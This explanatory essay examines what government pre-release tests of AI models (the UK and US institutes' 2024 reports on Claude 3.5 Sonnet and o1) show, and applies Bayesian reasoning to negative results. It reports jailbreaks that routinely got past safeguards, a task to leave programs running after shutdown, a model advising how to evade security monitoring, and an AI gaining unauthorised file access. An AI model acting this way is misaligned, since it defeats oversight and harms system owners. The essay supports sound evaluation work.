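# Do Government Pre-Release Tests That Find No Dangerous Capability Change Estimates of AI Risk?

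## Who tests AI models before release, and what a risk estimate is

Pre-deployment testing means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers test their own models, and since 2024 a British and an American government body have also tested some of the most advanced ones. In late 2024 the two bodies published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1 from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They found mostly modest gains over models that people could already use.

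It is hard to settle whether a government pre-release test that finds no dangerous capability should lower anyone's estimate of the danger from AI. One reason is that the meaning of the result depends on who runs the test, on whose terms, and which dangers they look for. The other is that a test can't measure everything people want to know about the danger, whether or not they worry about AI.

### The British institute

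The British body began as a small team inside government, which ministers set up in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce and aimed to build the first team in a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, according to the ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023).

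On 2 November 2023, during the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) gives its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That is a sensible aim for a testing body, since officials learn roughly where the technology stands even when a test finds nothing alarming.

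In February 2025 the next government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* narrowed its focus to the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The new focus excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

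### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) grew out of an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department, formally established it in February 2024, and two months later the American and British governments agreed to develop safety tests together, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

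In June 2025, President Trump's administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out its new duties. The centre was to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess rival countries' AI systems and resist foreign regulation that the U.S. government considers burdensome. Although the new name dropped the word "safety", FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the body's primary role to be more or less the same.

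The body was renamed again in 2026, after Trump began calling the technology "super intelligence", and by November it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties on NIST's page of the same name repeat those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". These duties matter when interpreting a test result because they influence what the testers look for. Tests that find no dangerous capability in hacking or biology do not measure dangers outside those fields, such as people losing control of AI systems that act on their own.

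The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told Associated Press that the White House recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could bias the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

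### Access by consent

Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model. The American arrangement relies on memoranda of understanding. NIST announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each gave US AISI a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

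Three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit its new directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, far more than the two joint reports alone would suggest, and some were of models that remained unreleased. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

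Britain's access is voluntary too, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Parliament would have to legislate to change that. The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had completed their own review, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and noted that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

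The White House then dropped the request. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of interruption.

The interruption was short, but it affects how to read the whole record. Government testers examine only the models that companies agree to submit and that politics allows them to submit, so nobody should count an untested model as one that passed. The gaps may not be random either. The British institute missed the latest version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos line, so British results alone would have given an observer no information about it.

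### What the testers do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as cyber-attacks or weapons work. One example is the 2024 test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For cyber security, US AISI set the model 40 publicly available challenges, and UK AISI set it 47, of which it had privately developed 32. Such challenges commonly follow the format of hacking competitions, in which organisers hide a piece of text on a deliberately vulnerable computer system and competitors show they could break in by finding it. Testers run the model as an agent, placing it in a virtual environment with software tools and prompting it to take one step after another until it succeeds or reaches the maximum number of steps. The score is the share of challenges solved. UK AISI also graded its tasks by the skill they require, and one of the grades was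 "cybersecurity apprentice".

In biology, the testers relied more on questions. US AISI gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks and compared its answers with those of human experts. The model scored higher in a second set-up that let it use bioinformatics software (programs for analysing biological data).

In each field the institutes also ran the same tests on three reference models already on the market: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the comparisons serve only to gauge relative improvement. If a new model scores about as well as the reference models, the testers have learned that it adds little to what is already available, but not that the available models are harmless.

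A negative result is a test that finds no capability at a level its readers would call dangerous, and a positive result is a test that finds such a capability. The definition relies on readers' judgment because NIST's overview gives scores and comparisons but no score at which a model becomes dangerous. If a model solves about a third of apprentice-level hacking tasks, one reader may conclude that it is a poor hacker, while another may wonder what the next model will solve.

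### Capability, safeguards and risk

People often confuse three things when they talk about whether a model is "safe". The first is capability, what the model can do at its best. The second is how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures developers build in to detect harmful requests and stop the model from answering them, and testers probe them with jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering anyway. The third is risk, the likelihood that serious harm happens.

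The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capabilities and safeguards separately. Its capabilities looked mostly unremarkable next to the reference models, but both institutes got past its safeguards with little trouble. Weak safeguards matter less on a model that can do little harm, while on a very capable model, strong safeguards may be all that prevents a determined attacker from misusing it. Because capability is tested separately, developers under the 2026 agreements frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do.

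Tests do not measure risk directly. NIST says the results of the safeguard tests "cannot on their own determine the model's risks", because companies may have other measures against misuse. Capability results cannot determine risk on their own either, in part because most of the relevant skills are dual use, as NIST notes. The knowledge that helps a researcher develop a medicine can help someone else do harm, and the same hacking skill serves attackers and defenders. How much harm results depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they need besides a model, and how well others defend themselves.

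A risk estimate therefore has to name an event and a period. "AI is dangerous" is not an estimate. "There is a 1% chance that someone uses this model in an attack that kills more than a thousand people within three years of its release" is one, whatever its merits. For misuse of a single model, it breaks down roughly like this:

risk = P(the model has the dangerous capability) × P(its safeguards fail, given the capability) × P(serious harm follows, given both)

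Testing helps estimate the capability and safeguard terms. The last term, the chance that harm follows, has to be estimated from the history of terrorism and crime, knowledge of laboratories and computer networks, and judgement. The formula also covers only people who misuse a model, not models that do harm without anyone asking them to, which has already happened. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Jailbreak tests are poorly suited to finding that kind of behaviour because the harmful intent in them comes from the user.

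### The optimist and the worried observer

Two imaginary people can show how such an estimate is used. The optimist thinks that serious harm from AI is unlikely and that the warnings are overblown. The worried observer thinks that serious harm is likely enough to justify slowing down. Public figures have expressed similar views. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "loss of control" over AI and called for companies to pace the development of new models, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The optimist need not go as far as Trump. These positions don't come with probabilities, so the numbers below are invented to show how the parts fit together.

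Suppose both observers put the chance that the safeguards fail at 90%, because they have seen how easily the institutes got past them. The optimist thinks a new model has a 10% chance of having the dangerous capability, and a 1% chance of causing serious harm if it has the capability and the safeguards fail. The worried observer puts these chances at 40% and 10%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a risk estimate of 0.09% for the optimist and 3.6% for the worried observer, which is forty times as high.

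Now suppose a very good test comes back negative, and both conclude that the chance the model has the capability is only 5%. The optimist's risk estimate drops to 0.045% and the worried observer's to 0.45%. The worried observer's estimate has fallen much further, as it should. But the estimates still differ by a factor of ten because the two disagree about what people would do with a dangerous model, which testing the model can't settle. Their wider estimates of AI risk, which also cover models not yet built, may change even less.

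The optimist and the worried observer also want different things from the tester. The optimist hopes for a long enough run of negative results across successive models to show that the warnings overstate what the technology can do, and would treat a positive result as a fault for the company to fix before launch. The worried observer values the test mainly because it may one day detect a danger early enough for someone to act. When a test finds nothing, this observer first asks whether it would have found the danger had it been there.

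## What the two joint reports of 2024 tested and found

To judge whether a test would have caught a danger, a reader needs to know how hard the tasks were, how many attempts the model got, and which other models took the same test. US AISI and UK AISI published those details for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after its release, and for o1 on 18 December, thirteen days after its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each company had seen initial findings before release, but the public had not. The system card that OpenAI (2024) published alongside o1, a document on the model's safety, mentioned the tests but not their results.

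Most of the gains were modest. The main exceptions were Sonnet's answers about DNA and protein sequences and o1's success with cryptography challenges. The testers also got past Sonnet's safeguards easily.

### How the institutes ran the tests

Before each full run, staff tried the model on a separate set of practice tasks, looked for faults that might be limiting its performance, and adjusted the prompts and software. They had to repeat these steps with o1 because the early version they received had trouble using tools and formatting its output.

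At each step of an agent test, the testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far, then carries out the action the model proposes.

For many tasks the institutes report Pass@N, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@10 makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt worked and try again. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and it can be much lower. In one UK AISI test, the model had to leave behind a program that would keep working after the testers shut the model down, even if an adversary tried to stop the program. o1 succeeded in 11% of single attempts, but it solved 57% of the task's 28 versions at least once in ten attempts. Upgraded Sonnet scored 21% and 71%. Of the tests in the two reports, this one is the most relevant to the worry about AI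 systems that resist control, but it measured only whether the models could do this when told to.

When testing o1, the institutes added upgraded Sonnet to the three reference models they had used in November. They did not run every reference model on every test. In November, US AISI ran o1-preview on its biology and hacking tests but on none of the software tests, and UK AISI's published comparisons did not include o1-preview.

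The institutes had also tuned their agent software specifically for the two Sonnet models. This was a cautious choice because it made the institutes more likely to notice if the upgraded Sonnet outperformed its rivals, but the tuning itself could also create performance gaps between models.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

| Field and tester | Test | Attempts per task | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model |
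|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, US AISI | LAB-Bench: 1,166 multiple-choice questions in five sets | Forced answer to each question | Slightly above human experts on sequences (with tools), level on tables, well below on three sets | Broadly comparable, but lower on sequences |
| Hacking, US AISI | Cybench: 40 public challenges | 10 | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking, UK AISI | 29 tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 10 | 90% | 82% (earlier Sonnet) |
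| Hacking, UK AISI | 14 tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 10 | 36% | 29% (earlier Sonnet) |
| AI development, US AISI | MLAgentBench: 9 tasks | 5 | 57% | 48% in the summary, 46% in the detailed results (earlier Sonnet) |
| Software engineering, UK AISI | 6 families of tasks | Varied | 66% | 64% (earlier Sonnet) |
| Machine learning, UK AISI | 2 families of tasks | Varied | 5% | 0% |
| General reasoning, UK AISI | 6 families of tasks | Varied | 47% | 35% (GPT-4o) |
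| Safeguards, US AISI | Harmful requests in three categories, four jailbreaks | n/a | At least half of answers rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness | Earlier Sonnet similarly vulnerable |
| Safeguards, UK AISI | Harmful questions and multi-step tasks | Varied | Testers routinely got past them | Earlier Sonnet also vulnerable |

On the hacking benchmark Cybench, upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best reference model solved 14. The challenges come from four professional-level competitions, and each has a record of how long the first human team took to solve it. Sixteen had taken the first team more than 75 minutes, and no model in either report solved any of them. The benchmark could therefore have detected a model that was much better at hacking.

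In UK AISI's grading, a technical non-expert might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The gain at apprentice level, from 29% to 36%, is one more task solved out of 14. Upgraded Sonnet improved more clearly on the easier tasks about exploiting a vulnerability, solving 14 of 17, while the earlier version solved 10.

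UK AISI also examined how close the model had come to solving tasks it failed, by having a human operator give it hints, correct its steps or supply part of the answer. On one task with three vulnerabilities, Sonnet consistently found two but could not complete the central step even with hints. On an easier task, it failed to write a working exploit even after the operator gave it the right strategy and some skeleton code. On a third, it made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. This is some of the best evidence in the report that the model's limits were real, because a model held back only by a poor test set-up should have improved a lot with that much help. However, it covers only three tasks.

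In biology, the five question sets covered sequences (600 questions), table reading (244), figure reading (181), laboratory protocols (108) and cloning, the copying and joining of pieces of DNA (33). US AISI gave Sonnet the bioinformatics software only for sequences and cloning, the two sets on which the human experts had been allowed to use tools. On sequences, Sonnet with the software did slightly better than the PhD-level experts and better than every reference model. The software made no clear difference on cloning, where Sonnet scored well below the experts.

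US AISI said the question sets on sequences, cloning and protocols may matter most for biological risk. Sonnet's win in one of them is the most notable capability result in the report, but it is hard to interpret. The questions covered ordinary laboratory work, and US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons. A model can also pick the right option by ruling out the others. US AISI considered multiple-choice tests most useful when a model falls far short of experts. It suggested that once a model matches experts, researchers should study whether people do better at real laboratory tasks with the model's help. UK AISI also ran biology tests but kept its findings private.

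The results of the software tests were mostly modest as well. MLAgentBench measures how well an agent can improve a machine-learning model, such as one that identifies sea creatures in photographs. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% matches the best human result. Upgraded Sonnet's lead over the earlier version was not statistically significant. It led by 12 points in UK AISI's general reasoning tests, but that comparison did not include o1-preview. When UK AISI included o1-preview a month later, on a slightly different set of tasks, o1-preview scored highest.

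The model's safeguards often failed under attack. US AISI sent the model harmful requests about cybercrime, about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and about other illegal activities, and an automated grader rated how helpful each answer was. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers got the lowest score. Under each of the four jailbreaks, at least half got one of the two highest scores. UK AISI used a simple template to raise the share of harmful multi-step tasks the model complied with from about one in eight to more than four in five. An attack it had written for the earlier Sonnet also worked on the new one without changes.

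Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less competent, which would limit the damage. UK AISI checked for this with graduate-level science questions, and its main attack left Sonnet's score almost unchanged. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. However, one public attack worked less well on upgraded Sonnet than on its predecessor. For the question sets, UK AISI scored whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate, so these results are better evidence of how easily the safeguards give way than of how much an attacker would gain.

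### OpenAI's o1

| Field and tester | Test | Attempts per task | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, US AISI | Cybench: 40 public challenges | 10 | 45% | 35% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| Hacking, UK AISI | "Technical non-expert" tasks, from a set of 47 challenges | 10 | 79% | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| Hacking, UK AISI | 13 "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, from the same set | 10 | 46% in the summary, 36% in the detailed results | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
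| Biology, US AISI | LAB-Bench: 1,166 multiple-choice questions in five sets | Forced answer to each question, with a majority vote over 20 answers on cloning | Below human experts on four sets, level on tables; level on cloning after the vote | Broadly comparable |
| AI development, US AISI | MLAgentBench: 8 tasks in the detailed results | 10 | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, UK AISI | Part of a suite of programming, machine-learning and reasoning tasks | 10 | 50% | 67% (upgraded Sonnet) |
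| Machine learning, UK AISI | Part of the same suite | 10 | 2% | 2% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| General reasoning, UK AISI | Part of the same suite | 10, or 3 for some question sets | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

The institutes did not test o1's safeguards, and their version of the model lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

o1's clearest gain was on Cybench. It solved 18 challenges, including every one that any reference model solved and three that none of them did. All three were about cryptography. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. The first human teams had needed between 36 and 65 minutes for these. o1 also kept solving more challenges late in its allowance of 100 messages, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress.

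UK AISI's tests did not show the same advantage. o1 scored below upgraded Sonnet on the non-expert tasks, and it solved no vulnerability discovery or exploitation task that all the other models had missed. Upgraded Sonnet solved one practitioner-level task that o1 failed. The evidence from both institutes fits a narrow gain in cryptography better than a general gain in hacking. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes' summary on NIST's website, gives the same interpretation.

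The apprentice-level score for o1 is uncertain because the report gives two figures. The summary gives 46%, the same as upgraded Sonnet, but the detailed results and the website give 36%. The lower figure doesn't quite fit, since no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. On either figure, o1 did no better than upgraded Sonnet, which was already public.

UK AISI reported one finding about hacking without a score. In extra tests, it found that o1-preview could warn users when a technique it recommended might set off security monitoring, and advise them on how to avoid that. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same. This kind of help might be useful to a real intruder, but a success rate on competition challenges would not measure it.

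In biology, o1 with tools came close to the experts on the sequence questions, whereas the upgraded Sonnet had beaten them. When US AISI ran each cloning question 20 times and took o1's most frequent answer, the model matched the experts. US AISI did not repeat this for the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. It also rewrote 200 sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. On these, o1 and most of the reference models did worse, which suggests that the multiple-choice scores had overstated their ability. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the key had 379, so the new format may have been a little too strict.

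The software results were level or lower. UK AISI still called its results for o1 "fairly strong", given the trouble the model had with tools. It also asked models to build a counterfeit of Anthropic's programming interface that would steal users' access keys, a task that took a human expert about an hour. o1 succeeded in three of ten attempts and the upgraded Sonnet in six. All four models in the published results succeeded at least once, including the earlier Sonnet, which had been on the market since June.

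### What the error bars cover

The institutes drew error bars of one standard error on either side of each average. They took the scores on all the tasks in a test, worked out the standard deviation, and divided it by the square root of the number of tasks (for o1, the number of tasks minus one):

standard error = standard deviation of the task scores / √N

The standard error is 8 percentage points for o1's 45% on 40 Cybench tasks and about 13 for upgraded Sonnet's 36% on 14 apprentice tasks, where the gap with the earlier version was only 7 points. If the tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, the true average lies within one standard error of the measured score about two-thirds of the time. The error bars therefore mostly reflect chance in which tasks the testers picked.

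Overlapping error bars can make a difference between two models look weaker than it is. On Cybench, the error bars of o1 and upgraded Sonnet overlap, but both models attempted the same tasks, and o1 solved every task that upgraded Sonnet solved, plus four more. If each of those four differences had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour o1 one time in 16. That is reasonable evidence of a real gain, though not a large one.

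The error bars also do not show how scores might change with a different agent design, as US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge. The two reports give a rough idea of how large that effect might be, because US AISI ran both versions of Sonnet on MLAgentBench twice. In December it allowed more messages and attempts and changed the rules for submitting work. On the eight tasks in both sets of detailed results, upgraded Sonnet averaged 58% in November and 49% in December, while the earlier Sonnet fell from 44% to 30%. Some of this may be chance, but shifts of 9 and 14 points for unchanged models are as big as most of the gaps between different models in the reports.

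The formula also fails in the case that matters most for a negative result, when every score is zero. The standard deviation is then zero, and so is the standard error, which wrongly implies certainty. In November, the upgraded Sonnet failed all eight tasks that required apprentice-level skill or more in planning and carrying out an attack. But a model able to solve 31% of such tasks would still fail eight in a row about one time in 20 (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). The eight failures therefore rule out a model that usually solves such tasks, but not one that sometimes does.

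### What "no dangerous capability" can mean

Neither institute set a threshold for dangerous capability, so a test that found none does not mean that the model scored below an agreed limit. UK AISI did have a difficulty scale, which runs from no skill to the skills of a well-resourced nation state. OpenAI (2024) set a threshold for its own scorecard, which rates models as low, medium, high or critical. The company can deploy only models that score medium or below with its safeguards in place.

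The choice of threshold could have changed the verdict. If the institutes had set it at the level of human experts in biology, upgraded Sonnet would have exceeded it on sequences but stayed well below it on cloning and protocols. The institutes set no official threshold, so readers apply their own. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, treated the biology and safeguard results as alarming.

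The institutes also state in both reports that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They call the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and add that judging the size and probability of the risks would require evidence beyond what the tests covered.

The phrase can also mean that a model is little better than the ones people already have, which is true of most of the scores in the two reports. If attackers can already use the earlier Sonnet to build the key-stealing interface, releasing o1 adds little to what they can do, at least for that task. The institutes also justified the comparison by noting that some of the reference models had been public for months, which gave some guide to real-world effects. An optimist can argue that if no disaster followed the earlier models, a new model of nearly the same ability is unlikely to cause one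 soon. A worried observer can reply that a few months is a short time, and that the baseline changes with each release. Upgraded Sonnet, for example, was the model under test in November and a reference model in December. A series of small increases in ability can add up to a large one without any single report finding much.

Finally, a test may find nothing because it is too weak to detect a capability. Both models failed every attack planning and execution task at apprentice level and above, but UK AISI said these tests were not thorough enough for strong conclusions. It also said that time constraints and the limits of the exercise prevented it from assessing the ceiling of o1's capabilities. Only two of its tasks required expert skill, and none required the skill of a nation state. Its tests left out three of the nine skill areas it listed, including social engineering, which means manipulating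 people to gain access. A low score on Cybench carries more weight because the benchmark had many hard challenges left for a stronger model to solve.

The biology results have the same weakness, for a different reason. US AISI carefully compared o1's performance with that of human experts, but without laboratory studies it remained uncertain how the scores might translate into real-world risk. A far more precise score on the same questions would not have resolved that uncertainty.

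## How far a negative result should move a probability

The joint reports gave scores but did not judge whether the models were dangerous. Readers can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much such a result should change their estimate. They need their starting probability and two facts about the test: how likely it is to find no dangerous capability if the model has one, and how likely if the model doesn't.

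### The likelihood ratio of a negative result

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1, and 5% means odds of 1/19, or about 0.053. Let D stand for "the model has the dangerous capability". In the odds form that Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) use in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, the rule for a negative result is:

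P(D | negative) / P(no D | negative) = [P(negative | D) / P(negative | no D)] × [P(D) / P(no D)]

The left side is the posterior odds and the last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction between them is the likelihood ratio. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a capability that is there, so P(negative | D) equals 1 − sensitivity. Specificity is the probability of a negative result when there is no danger, which is P(negative | no D). Therefore:

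likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Doctors use the same formula. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that a likelihood ratio of 0 excludes the disease and a ratio of 1 has no diagnostic value. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) works through a blood-sugar test for diabetes with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. A negative result has a ratio of 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, which lowers a person's chance of having diabetes from 10% to about 5%. A positive result would instead raise it to 57%.

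How far a negative result should move a probability depends mostly on the test's sensitivity and very little on its specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.9, cutting the specificity from 1 to 0.8 only raises the likelihood ratio from 0.1 to 0.125. With a specificity of 0.95, cutting the sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the ratio from 0.11 to 0.95, and a negative result then gives almost no reassurance. Doctors can estimate sensitivity by trying a test on patients who certainly have the disease. In 2024, AI testers had no comparable stock of models that they knew to be dangerous, so readers had to judge the tests' sensitivity for themselves.

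### Two readers, one result

Suppose now that the worried observer starts at 50% and the optimist at 5%, and that both put the specificity at 0.95. Their conclusions depend on the sensitivity they grant the test:

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Worried observer, from 50% | Optimist, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 48.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 34.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9.5% | 0.55% |
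| 0.99 | 0.011 | 1.0% | 0.06% |

If both accept a sensitivity of 0.9, the worried observer multiplies odds of 1 (50%) by 0.105 and ends at 9.5%. The optimist multiplies odds of 0.053 (5%) by the same number and ends at 0.55%. The gap between them shrinks from 45 percentage points to 9, but the worried observer's odds are still 19 times the optimist's, because multiplying both odds by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

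If the worried observer gives the test only a 0.1 chance of detecting a dangerous capability while the optimist gives it 0.9, they end at 48.6% and 0.55%. The gap has grown to 48 points and the ratio of their odds to 171, although both saw the same result and applied the rule correctly. They disagree about the test. The worried observer might think that the testers had too little time, or that the model could hide its ability, and the optimist might think neither.

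More results of the same kind won't bring the two observers' estimates together. If the test's sensitivity were 0.1, ten independent negative results would leave the worried observer's estimate at about 37%, and the observer would have little reason to treat the results as independent if every test had the same flaw. Evidence about the test itself would bring the estimates together.

### What ten failures prove

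One part of sensitivity does yield to calculation, namely how often a model could succeed and still fail every attempt the testers gave it. Medical researchers face this problem when a small trial of a new drug produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, derive the answer. If the true rate of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

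upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten attempts at a task fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 26%, compared with about 31% for the eight attack tasks that upgraded Sonnet failed. The limit is about 3% after 100 straight failures and falls below 1% after 299. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends estimating the limit as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. This is known as the "rule of three".

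The formula can also help plan a study. Carter and Woolson consider cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. To be 90% confident that an added treatment brings the rate below 31%, researchers need to test it on seven patients and find no hearing loss in any of them. Seven patients are enough because 31% is a high rate, and ruling out a rarer harm takes many more.

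Models usually got ten attempts per task in the joint reports, and how far ten failures should lower a probability depends on the success rate that counts as dangerous. A model that succeeds half the time would fail all ten attempts only about once in a thousand runs, so the test has a sensitivity of 99.9%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten about 60% of the time, which lowers the sensitivity to 40%. If a harmless model never succeeds, a reader who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that to 0.1% under the first definition and 37% under the second. Which definition is right depends on the attacker. A 5% success rate is almost certainly enough for someone who can try 100 times unnoticed, but probably not for someone who gets one attempt before the alarm sounds.

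The institutes had a near miss of this kind when o1 solved a cryptography challenge only once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so the institutes could easily have recorded that challenge as unsolved in a rerun.

The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the set-up is the one an attacker would use. If testers make ten attempts with a poor prompt, the limit applies only to the model's performance with that prompt. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about medicine. Before accepting that a drug had no side effects, a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

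### Results that everyone expected

A reader's probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they could hold afterwards, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is:

P(D) = P(negative) × P(D | negative) + P(positive) × P(D | positive)

The worried observer who grants a sensitivity of 0.1 expects a negative result 92.5% of the time. That result leads to 48.6%, and a positive one leads to 66.7%, and the weighted average is the 50% they started from. Surprising results therefore have to do most of the moving. Rearranging the equation gives a ceiling on the fall, in percentage points, after a negative result:

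largest possible fall = [P(positive) / P(negative)] × [1 − P(D)]

A reader who estimates the risk at 50% and is 95% sure that the testers will find nothing can lower that estimate by at most 2.6 percentage points when they find nothing. Many readers of the first joint report were probably in a similar position, since the upgraded Sonnet had been on the market for four weeks without any obvious disaster.

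The ceiling is less restrictive for someone who starts with a low estimate. The optimist at 5% who accepts a sensitivity of 0.9 expects a negative result 91% of the time, and that result still cuts their estimate by a factor of nine, to 0.55%. The fall is only 4.45 percentage points, but whether that counts as "not much" depends on the stakes. For a disaster with a very large death toll, the difference between 5% and 0.55% could justify quite different precautions.

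Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, describes the "martingale property" of Bayesian updating. It implies that people who know in advance that any result the government publishes will raise their estimate of the risk, or that any result will lower it, should already have changed that estimate. A worried observer can still consistently change their estimate only slightly after a negative result and sharply after a positive one, as long as they thought a positive result unlikely even from a dangerous model.

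### One model's share of the long-run risk

Suppose the worried observer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, from any model, at 20%, and thinks that one of those 20 points comes from misuse of the model under test. A negative result from a perfect test would lower the estimate to 19%. A negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 cuts the chance that the model has the capability from 50% to 9.5%, which removes about 0.8 of a point and lowers the estimate to 19.2%.

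To lower the other 19 points, the observer would have to infer something about later models. That inference can be reasonable if the observer's forecast implied that models of this generation would already be dangerous, because a trustworthy negative result is then evidence against the forecast as well as about the tested model. Someone who expected the danger to arrive in 2030 learns very little from a clean test in 2024, because they already expected one. An optimist may object that if a theory always places the danger a few years ahead, any number of clean tests will be consistent with it. Forecasters can address this by writing down beforehand what a test in a given year should find if their theory is right.

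### Can a negative result push two people in opposite directions?

Both observers lowered their estimates, though the gap between them grew. Psychologists use the term belief polarization only when people who disagree see the same evidence and each becomes more convinced. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies on whether it deters crime, and both groups became surer of their original view. Many psychologists took this as clear evidence of bias.

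Jern and colleagues argue that two people can rationally move in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose two spectators see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both can tell that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the better player, and the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is. Jern and colleagues prove that people can't move in opposite directions if they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, whatever their priors. They can if some other factor also influences the evidence and they disagree about that factor, as the spectators do about who is playing white. In simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, beliefs diverged in only about 5% to 12% of cases.

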